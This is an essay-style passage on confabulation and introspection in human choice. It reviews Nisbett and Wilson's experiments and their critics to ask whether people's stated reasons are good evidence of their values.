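# Confabulated reasons and choice blindness: what stated justifications show about human values

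## What a stated reason could be evidence of

A stated reason is what a person says when someone asks why they chose, judged or acted as they did. People rarely have trouble giving one. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) lists some of the questions social scientists had asked people, including why they liked a political candidate or a detergent, why they married or divorced, and why they moved to a new home. Psychologists who checked such answers against the actual causes of a choice found that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. Whether this means that justifications reveal little about what people value, as is often concluded, depends on what a stated reason is supposed to be evidence of.

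### Renting a flat

Take a woman who rents a flat and tells a friend that she took it "because it is close to work".

The friend will probably hear a claim about what caused the choice. From here on, a cause means a factor whose removal or change would have altered the choice or its probability. The claim is therefore testable, at least in principle, by seeing whether she would still sign if the same flat were forty minutes from her office. Perhaps she saw five flats that day, this one last and with the sun coming in, and would have taken it anywhere in the city. In that case, the flat is still close to work, but its closeness didn't cause her choice.

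She may also be telling her friend what justifies choosing the flat. A justifying reason counts in favour of a choice, whether or not it led to the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls this a "normative" reason and separates it from a "motivating" reason, the consideration in light of which the person acts. In its example, a Chancellor taxes sugary drinks. The tax is justified because it will reduce child obesity, but she introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

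The reasons that justify an action can differ from the reasons that motivate it, even when nobody is corrupt. Someone who hoovers early in the morning may see two reasons for it (there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour) and act on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this possibility central to his argument that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. People can also be moved to act by something that doesn't justify the action, as when Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. And some causes are not considerations at all. For example, the order in which a tenant viewed properties could sway her choice without her ever weighing it.

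Her answer could also be evidence of what she values, meaning what she cares about fairly consistently across situations and would stand by on reflection. Closeness to work is not much of a value in itself. She may prize her evenings, hate buses, or dread being late, and her answer fits each of these equally well. It also fits a passing mood after a bad week of commuting.

Finally, she may want her listener to believe certain things about her. She might tell her manager about the short commute and her sister about the light, and both reasons could be true. A post on the Brains blog, *Confabulatory explanations*, points out that a confident answer has social advantages over "I don't know", so people have some incentive to give a reason even when none comes to mind.

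### Confabulation, lying, error and rationalization

People confabulate when they sincerely answer a question about themselves without basing the answer on the relevant facts, and don't realize this. The term comes from clinical practice. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage and a poor memory, who has been married for thirty years and has four children. He says he has been married for four months, and when asked how he can already have four children, he says they are adopted. He is filling a gap in his memory with something plausible, with no intention to deceive. Researchers later extended the term to healthy people who explain everyday choices without fully knowing how they made them.

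Confabulation differs from lying because the confabulator is sincere, while a liar knows that the story is false or unsupported. Confabulation is harder to distinguish from ordinary error. Bortolotti draws that distinction using three imaginary shoppers, based on an experiment in which the position of stockings on a table influenced people's choices. Each shopper picks the rightmost of four identical pairs and says that it was the brightest.

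- Sylvia really did believe that the pair was the brightest, and chose it for that. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself, so she has made an ordinary mistake.
- Roberto chose the pair because of where it lay, and has no idea that he did. He confabulates.
- Swati also chose by position, but she took "why?" as a request for good reasons and did not try to give a history of her choice. Her answer is a poor justification, since the pairs are identical, but she never meant it as a causal claim.

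Roberto, Sylvia and Swati all say the same words. Anyone who scores Swati's answer as a false report of a cause has misunderstood her, and the question "why did you choose that?" makes that misunderstanding more likely. Bortolotti thinks Roberto is the most plausible model of real participants, but she grants that some may resemble Sylvia or Swati.

Rationalization is the defence of a conclusion already reached. Its mark is the order of events: the verdict comes first, then a search for support. Bortolotti's discussion of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt supplies the standard case. Haidt gave people a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people judged it wrong and then struggled to say why, and some cited inbreeding or damage to the relationship, which the story rules out. Haidt's reading is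 that an emotional reaction produced the verdict and the reasons came later. (One could reply that a person who thinks incest wrong as such owes no further reason.)

A rationalizer is also confabulating if they believe that arguments they thought of after reaching a verdict led them to it, but not if they know that disgust came first. Motive does not neatly separate rationalization from confabulation either. Wilson and Dunn's review *Self-Knowledge* distinguishes motivational limits on self-knowledge, such as repression, from limits that would exist even if nobody had anything to hide. Bortolotti's examples include a company director who learns about implicit bias at a workshop, refuses to believe that it applies to her, and goes on praising the confidence of the men she hires. Unlike Roberto, she has a motive for not examining whether she is biased.

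Researchers disagree about whether a confabulated answer must be false. Some of the definitions that Bortolotti surveys require inaccurate stories or false beliefs; others require only that the claim lack support. The philosopher William Hirstein takes the second view. According to a review of his book *Brain Fiction*, he describes confabulation as unknowingly making ill-grounded claims that one should know are ill-grounded. Bortolotti also prefers ill-groundedness, because a person with no access to the facts can still say something true by accident. That seems right, and it matters when we treat stated reasons as evidence. The tenant may say "close to work" only because people often say that about flats. If the location also happened to be what drew her, a friend who believes her is right by luck.

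Hirstein's "should know" is more awkward, because it is hard to see how Roberto should have known about the effects of position, which people mostly learn about by studying psychology. Bortolotti and Cox, in *Faultless ignorance* (2009), find that existing definitions of this general type do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation, so some imprecision about borderline cases is unavoidable.

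### Introspective access and self-interpretation

To state her reasons correctly more often than luck would allow, the tenant needs some way of knowing how she chose. One candidate is introspective access, which is knowledge of her own mental process that she doesn't infer from behaviour or general theory. The rival candidate is self-interpretation, in which she infers her own reasons as she would a flatmate's, from what she did, the circumstances, and what people generally want.

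The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended something close to the rival view in 1949, and a review of *The Opacity of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls Peter Carruthers Ryle's heir. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) accepts that people can introspect what they perceive and imagine. But he argues that they know their own attitudes (judgments, decisions, intentions) only by interpreting themselves, quickly and unconsciously, with the same faculty they use to read other minds.

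Nisbett and Wilson give an everyday example. A man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, came up with a plausible answer, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies had not been there. His answer draws on a causal theory, which is a prior belief about what usually makes people choose or feel something. On this account, a stranger could explain his enjoyment as well as he can, except that the stranger wouldn't know who his enemies were.

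Nisbett and Wilson's claim is about mental processes, while Carruthers's also covers attitudes, so one can accept the first without the second. A person may know directly that she wants the flat but have no awareness of how she came to want it. In an example Nisbett and Wilson borrow from the psychologist George Miller, people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they recalled it, they can only say that it came to them.

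People can interpret themselves without confabulating. If the tenant infers her reason from her memory of deleting every listing more than two miles from her office, she is interpreting herself on good evidence. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, make a related point against Carruthers. If every product of interpretation were a confabulation, someone who consciously works out what she must have been thinking last week would be confabulating. They assume that Carruthers means only the false products.

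Some theorists take a middle position, holding that people sometimes interpret themselves and at other times know their thoughts without interpretation. Carruthers calls them "dual method" theorists in an essay for the National Humanities Center (2011). If they are right, confabulation can be real and still not affect many stated reasons.

### The sceptical argument

The case against stated reasons as evidence of values runs as follows.

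1. People often name as their reason something that did not cause the choice, and miss what did.
2. Neither they nor a listener can tell such reports from accurate ones.
3. Everyday justifications come from the same process.
4. A justification is evidence of a value only so far as it reports what moved the choice.

Therefore stated justifications are weak evidence of values.

The argument needs all four premises. If speakers or listeners could spot the bad reports, they could discard them and keep the rest. If everyday justifications came from some better process, the errors would be confined to the laboratory. Premise 4 turns a finding about causes into a conclusion about values, and Nisbett and Wilson did not set out to show it. They warned that social scientists may mislead themselves by asking people what influenced their evaluations, choices or behaviour.

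**Misnamed causes.** Testing Premise 1 calls for experiments in which the researcher controls the cause. She varies one factor at random, measures how far choices shift, and then asks people why they chose as they did. People have missed a cause if they never mention a factor that shifted their choices, and named a false one if they credit a factor that had no effect. But this method compares groups, so it can show that position moved some shoppers without showing that it moved Roberto. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that participants may often have been right to call some other factor more important. Choice blindness experiments, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make, avoid part of this problem. Neither design shows how often people misname causes in everyday life, because experimenters pick situations in which they expect people to make mistakes.

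The way people state a reason might show whether it is accurate. To test this, researchers could compare confidence ratings, hesitations and wording between people whose reasons are accurate and people whose reasons are not. They could also give strangers both kinds of transcript and see whether they can sort them better than chance. Carruthers holds that people confabulate under the impression that they are introspecting. Fiala and Nichols object that nobody asked the participants whether they thought they were introspecting, and that several well-known confabulations begin with some form of "I don't know". They admit that this evidence is anecdotal and call for controlled studies. Even a modest difference between accurate and inaccurate reports would be useful, because it would let a listener give shaky answers less weight.

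**The same process.** Researchers test premise 3 mainly through the observer comparison. They describe the situation to outsiders, ask what would influence a person in it, and compare the outsiders' guesses with the choosers' own reports. If the two match, including in their errors, we need not suppose that the choosers consulted anything private. Agreement on correct answers is less informative because, when the real cause is also the obvious one, a chooser could introspect it and an outsider could guess it. Cases in which the cause is peculiar to the person are more informative.

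It also matters when people are asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say that they questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, and that their studies cannot show that people could never be accurate. Showing that would require interrupting people in the middle of a choice or coaching them to attend to it. A tenant who spent three weeks comparing commute times may also relate to her reasons differently than a shopper who picked up some stockings.

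Premise 4, which moves from causes to values, is partly a philosophical claim, but evidence bears on it. Useful evidence would show whether people who give a reason also act on it in other choices, give something up for it, and still endorse it after learning what really swayed them. Bortolotti notes that nobody knows whether the people who praised a pair of stockings for its texture would pick the softest pair next time.

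It helps to be explicit about what "weak evidence" means. The strength of a stated reason R as evidence for a value V is the ratio

P(R | V) / P(R | not V),

the chance that a person gives the reason if she holds the value, divided by the chance that she gives it if she does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts at even odds on whether the tenant cares about a short commute. If 60% of people who care would say "close to work" and so would 50% of people who do not, hearing it moves the listener from 50% to about 55%. If only 10% of the people who do not care would say it, the listener moves to about 86%. A shared stock of respectable reasons for renting flats would push the ratio towards 1, which is the sceptic's worry in its most exact form. But the ratio contains no term for what caused the choice. A woman who took the flat for its light, and wrongly says that she took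 it for the commute, may still be much likelier to say so if she hates commuting.

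## Nisbett and Wilson: people who misname the causes of their choices

Most of the support for Premise 1, the claim that people often misname the causes of their choices, goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Nisbett and Wilson drew on other psychologists' experiments, unpublished interviews, and a series of small studies of their own. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but noted that no empirical research programme was continuing its work. The argument therefore depends heavily on the quality of a few old experiments.

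### Experiments from before 1977

The oldest example is a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier set in 1931. He hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together using whatever was lying around. They easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords. Most could not find a fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Once they were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and they typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got the idea, they said it had just dawned on them, or it was the only thing left. One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

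Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. These people may have named the most plausible hint they had seen, rather than correctly observed their own thinking. Maier had shown some participants another hint first, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had established was no help. All of those participants credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

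The psychologists Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants insisted that the other people had not influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked. This evidence is weaker than Maier's, since few people would want to admit that they ignored an apparent epileptic seizure because others could hear it too. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this motive for denial.

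Other participants did not notice that they had changed their minds. People who write an essay against their own view, and believe they freely agreed to do so, tend to move towards the view in the essay. Bem and McConnell (1970) asked people who had done this what they had thought a week earlier. These participants said they had held their new opinion all along, while a control group remembered its old opinions accurately.

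Goethals and Reckman (1973) had high school students discuss whether to bus children between schools for racial integration. A student working for the experimenters argued against each group's shared opinion, and most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. They then recalled having opposed it before the discussion, even though the experimenters had reminded them that their original answers were on file. None reported that the discussion had changed their position. These students could not have named the cause of the change because they did not know they had changed their minds. They were also wrong about what they had believed a week or two before, which is a more worrying error for anyone who wants to learn people's values by asking.

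Nisbett had also interviewed participants in his earlier experiments but had not published their answers. In one experiment, he and Schachter gave people a dummy pill and told some of them that it would cause palpitations and trembling. Those people tolerated four times as much electric current as people who could blame only the shocks for such symptoms. When asked why he had taken so much, a typical participant guessed that he had got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the hypothesis, the rest typically replied that many people probably did think that way, but that they had not.

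In a similar study by Storms and Nisbett, insomniacs who expected a dummy pill to keep them alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before. They said this was because an exam was over or a quarrel was being settled.

What the experimenters said about the pill affected what participants did, but the participants left it out of their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson argue that this would be true even if the psychologists' own theory of the participants' mental steps were wrong, so such an error would not matter much.

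### Detergents and word pairs

Nisbett and Wilson thought this older evidence had gaps. Much of it came from experiments that deceived people, and Maier had used a single spatial puzzle, which may be hard to describe in words. For their own studies, they chose everyday judgments, used deception sparingly, and made sure participants knew about both the stimulus and their own response.

Nisbett and Wilson also say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They thought this bias did little harm because they were bad at predicting which stimuli would matter. Most of the stimuli they expected to have an effect had none, and many they expected to have no effect had one. This fairly answers the suspicion that they rigged each result, but it leaves open how common such errors are in everyday life.

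In the first study, 81 male students memorized a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. For instance, "ocean-moon" was supposed to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight prompts worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

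Some of those answers may have been right. If a prompt raises the frequency from 10% to 20%, about half of the prompted students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and their mothers' habits could well be the reason. For the other half, the prompt may have worked only because Tide was already familiar. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient causes. But students with good insight into their own associations would have mentioned the word pairs about half the time, and these students almost never did.

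When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. To check how accurate these reports were, Nisbett and Wilson took each target word and divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced, which they got by comparing prompted with unprompted students. Perfect insight would give 100%. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

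### The stockings

The best-known result in the paper was an accident. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 378 passers-by to choose the best of four different nightgowns, and another 52 to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. A plan to vary how the garments smelled failed, but the interviewers noticed that people heavily favoured whichever garment was furthest to the right. For the stockings, Nisbett and Wilson reported a preference for the right-most pair over the left-most of almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman.

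Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from a later report by Wilson and Nisbett as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right. With 52 people, those shares correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, so the rightmost pair was chosen three and a half times as often as the leftmost. If position made no difference, we would expect about 13 choices for each pair, and differences this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

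The two right-hand pairs drew 11 more people than they would have if the choices had been evenly split. To explain that excess, position need only have swayed about a fifth of the participants, and the rest could have been telling the truth when they denied its influence. The positive reasons they gave are harder to defend, since no quality of the knit or weave could make one of four identical pairs the best. At most, some of them sincerely saw a difference that wasn't there, like Sylvia in Bortolotti's example.

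Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. To explain the effect, they also suggest that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen more. If so, the order of inspection influenced the choice, and a shopper who denied that the location on the table had influenced her would not have been badly wrong.

Later work on position has produced mixed results. Kruglanski and colleagues found that passers-by preferred the right-most of several athletic socks only when under time pressure. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues found this preference in only one spatial arrangement, and that people could predict it when they had enough detail to imagine the situation. Nakajima and colleagues estimated that diners in a Japanese cafeteria took an average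 of 66 pairs of chopsticks from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right.

By contrast, Christenfeld's 1995 study of Californian supermarkets found that shoppers preferred the middle. When a product filled three rows, 52% of purchases came from the centre row. Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012), in *Preferring the One in the Middle*, found the same preference with five identical pairs of socks arranged vertically. Bar-Hillel's survey *Location, Location, Location* (2011) reports that such studies most often find an advantage for the middle, although people sometimes favour the first or last position.

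Which hand people use may explain part of the disagreement. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, which led people to shop with the other hand. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63% from the leftmost. It is unclear how far this applies to passers-by who only had to say which stockings were best.

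Position does seem to affect choices between identical things, though people won't always favor the right-hand side. This evidence concerns only what people chose. Support for two other often-cited results is thin. There seems to be no direct replication of the part of the stocking study in which interviewers asked for reasons and nobody mentioned position, and the paper's word-pair results come from a single sample of 81 students.

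### The warm and the cold teacher

Nisbett and Wilson thought their study of a college teacher, reported in full in *The Halo Effect* (1977), was perhaps the most remarkable of the set. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. Half saw a version in which he was friendly and said he enjoyed class discussion. The others saw him explain that he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading.

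On an 8-point scale, students gave the warm teacher an average of 5.48 for likability and the cold one 3.18. They also disagreed about his looks. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent irritated about half of the first group and nearly all of the second. Another 34 students watched the interviews with the sound off, and they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both. This rules out the possibility that he had simply smiled more in the warm version. (A silent film could not show whether he had also softened his accent.)

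The experimenters asked some students whether how much they liked the teacher had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most said no. They asked other students whether those features had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version said that all three had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that these students had cause and effect backwards, because disliking what he said had made them dislike his face and voice. One young woman protested that she had judged his appearance "before he even began talking" and had not changed her mind.

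The detailed results show that students who saw the warm teacher were divided over whether his features had influenced their liking, although *Telling More Than We Can Know* says they denied it. For his mannerisms and accent, roughly equal numbers said that the feature had raised their liking, lowered it, or made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that the students who saw the cold teacher could be partly right, because his accent might have been unattractive in itself and made students like him less. The students who saw the warm version would then be wrong to think that it hadn't. The experimenters varied what the man said, not how much people liked him, so they had to infer that dislike came before the judgment of his looks. The study shows most clearly that his words changed how students saw his face, while most of them believed that they had rated his face independently of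 how they felt about him.

### Influences that had no effect

In three further studies, people credited things that had made no measurable difference.

- The experimenters gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. For some readers they cut a description of the baby's messy crib, or one of the baby's appearance, or both. The cuts changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a 7-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib description said that it had increased the impact.
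- Another 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some watched with a power saw running in the hall, and others with the projector out of focus. Neither lowered their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said that it had.
- A further 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Telling some of them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage" did not change their predictions. A majority said that it had, and more than 80% of that majority said that it had made them willing to take more.

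Nisbett and Wilson found reasonably good accuracy in only one case, the out-of-focus projector. Most students who watched the blurred film said, correctly, that the poor focus had not affected their ratings, but 27% said it had lowered at least one.

In these studies, unlike the stocking study, the average can stay the same while some people's ratings rise and others' fall, so a reader who says that the crib passage moved her may be right about herself. Participants may also have been agreeing with the experimenter, who had just apologized for the noise and asked whether it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson mention this risk, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) makes it central to its criticism of their whole paper. I therefore put less weight on these results than on Maier's, where participants credited a useless hint instead of the one that had helped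 them.

### Where the answers come from

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation starts from the fact that people who had only read a description of an experiment tended to make the same mistakes as those who had taken part. Readers who never saw the crib description predicted almost exactly the effect that the other readers wrongly reported. Outsiders who heard about the word pairs guessed which prompts would work, and their guesses matched the students' reports better than either matched the prompts' actual effects.

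Nisbett and Wilson propose that participants and outsiders drew on the same causal theories. When someone asks a shopper why she chose a pair of stockings, she thinks of possible causes, usually ones that stood out or that the question draws attention to. She judges how plausibly each would make a person like stockings, and she reports a plausible one. She would therefore cite the weave rather than the pair's position on the table, which seems an implausible reason to like stockings.

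People's theories about why they act can come from several places. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light was changing. Others are assumptions people absorb from their culture, such as the idea that people like being given flowers. A few come from experience, as when a golfer notices that he is grouchy whenever he fails to break 100. When none of these helps, people can still look for a cause that resembles the effect. Nisbett and Wilson think people usually go wrong by applying a sound theory to a case it doesn't fit, and they don't think most of the theories are false.

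This account predicts that people will report a cause correctly when it is salient and plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes to distract them. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. People should do badly with causes that seem too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they saw things, and with things that didn't happen, such as someone not smiling at them. They should also do worse as time passes, because they forget the real influences and fill in conventional ones.

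Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the prediction by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how each fact had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions instead, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

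| Judgment | Participants' reports with the true effects | Participants' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that an academic record ought to count, but had almost no accuracy on the other judgments. The observers did just as well on intelligence, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Each figure compares group averages across only five facts, so the results are less decisive than they look, and critics later attacked the statistics.

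Nisbett and Wilson use the same reasoning to explain away some of the best evidence against them. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, with at least some accuracy, how much weight they give to different pieces of information. Nisbett and Wilson answer that these professionals learned the weights in training, so they could have stated them before seeing any cases. They suggest a sensible test, still only a proposal in 1977, of whether a stockbroker's account of how he decides predicts his decisions any better than his account of how another stockbroker decides.

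People often feel certain about why they acted, which is puzzling if they are only judging plausibility. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel confident when they have a few salient and plausible causes to choose from, whether or not any of them is the real one. Daily life rarely corrects the mistake. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide he must have been exhausted. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about confidence, a listener who trusts the most confident speakers will sometimes be trusting the most conventional answers, which bears directly on Premise 2.

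People may also confuse the process of thinking with its contents, which they can observe privately. Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows her own history and what she is attending to and feeling, and that she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. This knowledge can also help her explain her reactions better than an observer could. If a man has always hated being slapped on the back by strangers and it happens at a party, he can explain his irritation when a bystander might not. Nisbett and Wilson think such cases are rare, but they did not design their studies to look for them. They asked about stockings, detergents and a stranger's job application, and few participants would have had a long personal history with these to draw on.

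## Whether wrong reports show a lack of self-knowledge

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson mostly accepted that participants had given wrong or incomplete answers, but disputed what this showed. A shopper may know what she was thinking as she compared the stockings and still not know that their position affected her. Premise 1 is only that people often misname the causes of their choices, so it could be true even if people know their own thoughts well. Most of the critics attacked the broader conclusion that many readers drew from the 1977 paper, that people have little idea how they think.

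### What a participant could have noticed

In the word-pair study, the experimenters detected the influence of each pair by comparing students who had seen it with students who hadn't. No student could make that comparison, because each went through the experiment only once, in one group. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies participants access to it. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, explains, apparently as a joke, how to use the method to prove that people lack insight. The researcher deceives people, varies something between groups, and asks each person what was varied. When they can't say, the researcher concludes that they don't understand their own behaviour.

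This is a good excuse for leaving out a cause but does little to excuse naming a false one. Some of Maier's participants overlooked the swinging cord and credited the useless twirling weight instead. The objection also doesn't do much to support people's claims about what caused their choices. A friend might want to know whether the tenant would have signed for the same flat across town. If people can't observe what they would have done in other circumstances, their answers to such questions must be partly guesswork, however well they know their own thoughts.

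Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop a related argument that they credit to Smith and Miller. They distinguish the information that triggers a decision from the earlier events that supplied it. Suppose your mother told you when you were a child that spinach is a good source of iron. You have forgotten this, but you believe that spinach is healthy, and you order it for that reason. It would be odd to attribute the decision to an unconscious influence, since you can correctly report the belief you acted on.

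Newell and Shanks think the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. A shopper might look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair if it is no worse than the one before. With identical stockings, she would end up with the rightmost pair even though she judged quality at every step. She would be right to say that she chose by quality and to deny that she chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

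This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation. If the shoppers had followed the rule strictly, all of them would have taken the rightmost pair, but only about 40% did. Newell and Shanks mainly object that nobody asked the shoppers how they had compared the stockings, which could have shown whether they knew.

*Telling Just What We Know (2025)*, an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study rest on two confusions. Sceptics treat the causes of a decision process as if they were the process itself, though only the process is a proper target of introspection. They also treat reasoning and retrospection as if they were introspection. A shopper who explains her choice afterwards is remembering and reasoning, so her mistakes tell us little about how well she could have observed her thoughts as she had them. If so, introspection matters less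 to the argument about values than it first seemed, because the tenant, too, can only remember and reason when her friend asks her afterwards why she signed the lease.

### Processes and their products

Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people have little or no access to their mental processes, though they can know what those processes produce. Smith and Miller reply that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that their position is impossible to falsify.

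Mental arithmetic shows why it is hard to separate the products of thinking from the process. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the example of someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head. She can report that she multiplied 45 by 7, carried a 3, got 315, and reached 765. She can't report how she knows that 3 and 4 make 7, because the answer simply comes to her. The 315 is both the product of one step and part of the process of reaching 765. A defender of Nisbett and Wilson could call everything she reports a product and everything she can't report a process, but then no evidence could count against their claim.

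Smith and Miller also suspect that Nisbett and Wilson had a motive for claiming that people lack access to their reasoning. According to the theory behind the insomnia experiment, people slept better because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Their sleep changed as the theory predicted, but when asked, they didn't report any such reasoning. This looks like a problem for the theory, unless people have no access to reasoning of that kind. The data do show that participants left the pill out of their explanations. They don't show that participants reasoned about the pill without knowing it, because we would equally expect them to leave it out if they had never reasoned about it.

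The psychologist Peter White published a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson in 1980. Johansson and colleagues quote him writing in 1987 that nobody had yet defined the distinction clearly, despite several attempts. He thought the original proposal had been reduced to a simpler claim, that knowing what went on in your mind between a stimulus and your response doesn't make your account of the causes any more accurate. He found the tests of even this claim inconclusive.

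### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon suggest that it is more useful to separate what people can report from what they can't by asking what they were attending to and whether it was still in memory when they spoke.

In their model, short-term memory takes in whatever a person attends to and holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. New information soon pushes old items out. Some reach long-term memory first, but storing a new item there takes roughly eight to ten seconds of processing. Well-practised steps don't use short-term memory, so they leave nothing to report. This is why the woman doing arithmetic can't say how she added 3 and 4, and why an experienced driver may be unable to describe how she changes gear.

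The instructions therefore matter a great deal. A person who thinks aloud during a task says whatever is in her short-term memory, putting any images into words. Ericsson and Simon expect this to slow her down slightly but not to change how she does the task. Asking her to explain herself is different, because she has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored and work out how they fit together. Ericsson and Simon warn that in many activities people may have no direct access to their motives and reasons, or no access at all.

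The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a participant can say yes without remembering anything. Her answer is better evidence if she names X in response to an open question, and better still if she mentions it unprompted while recounting what she did. Applied researchers had already found a way to avoid vague theorizing when they asked pilots returning from combat to recall one occasion when they felt badly disoriented, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

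By these standards, Nisbett and Wilson asked some questions that participants couldn't answer from memory. For example, they asked readers of *Rabbit, Run* how the story would have affected them without the description of the crib. None of them had read that version, so they could only imagine its effect. Ericsson and Simon conclude that reports in such studies are inaccurate because researchers ask for information that participants never attended to and therefore have to infer. Nisbett and Wilson would agree that participants infer their answers, but the two pairs of researchers disagree about how much of ordinary thinking people attend to and can therefore report.

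*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) tested these ideas on 24 students. The tasks were adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing visual patterns. Each student did one task in silence and one while thinking aloud. In the other two, they reported their thinking immediately after each problem. For some of these reports they saw only their own answer, and for others they saw the original problem again.

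Students forgot a lot even over this short interval. When given only their answers, they reported 25% fewer thoughts about the addition problems and 74% fewer about the visual patterns than students had voiced while working on them. Mentions of the early steps fell by 82%, compared with 30% for the final steps.

Seeing the problem again had the opposite effect on addition. Students who saw it again reported an average of 13.3 thoughts, compared with 10.1 for those who had talked while adding. Russo and colleagues suspect that students were redoing the sum and reporting the new steps as memories. Some of the extra thoughts may have been real ones that people thinking aloud had no time to voice, so we can't calculate an exact rate of fabrication from these figures. Still, sums are about the easiest case for reconstruction, because anyone who knows how to add can produce a convincing account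 of having done it, just as the tenant, who knows how people choose flats, could produce a convincing account of choosing one.

Thinking aloud also caused problems because it changed students' accuracy, raising it by 20 percentage points on the gambles and lowering it by 14 on addition. Ericsson and Simon's theory had allowed for trouble with addition, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory, but not for a change on the gambles. The visual patterns seemed likely to be affected because students had to translate them into words, but accuracy on them did not change significantly. Russo and colleagues therefore recommend checking each task against a silent group. Students may have tried harder on the gambles because someone was listening. If so, asking people to voice their reasons can change the decision that the reasons are supposed to explain.

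### What a test of awareness must do

Newell and Shanks set out four criteria for deciding whether someone was unaware of an influence.

- **Reliability.** Things that don't affect the choice, such as a wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the report either.
- **Relevance.** The question should concern only information that bears on the behaviour.
- **Immediacy.** The report should come during the choice, if asking doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
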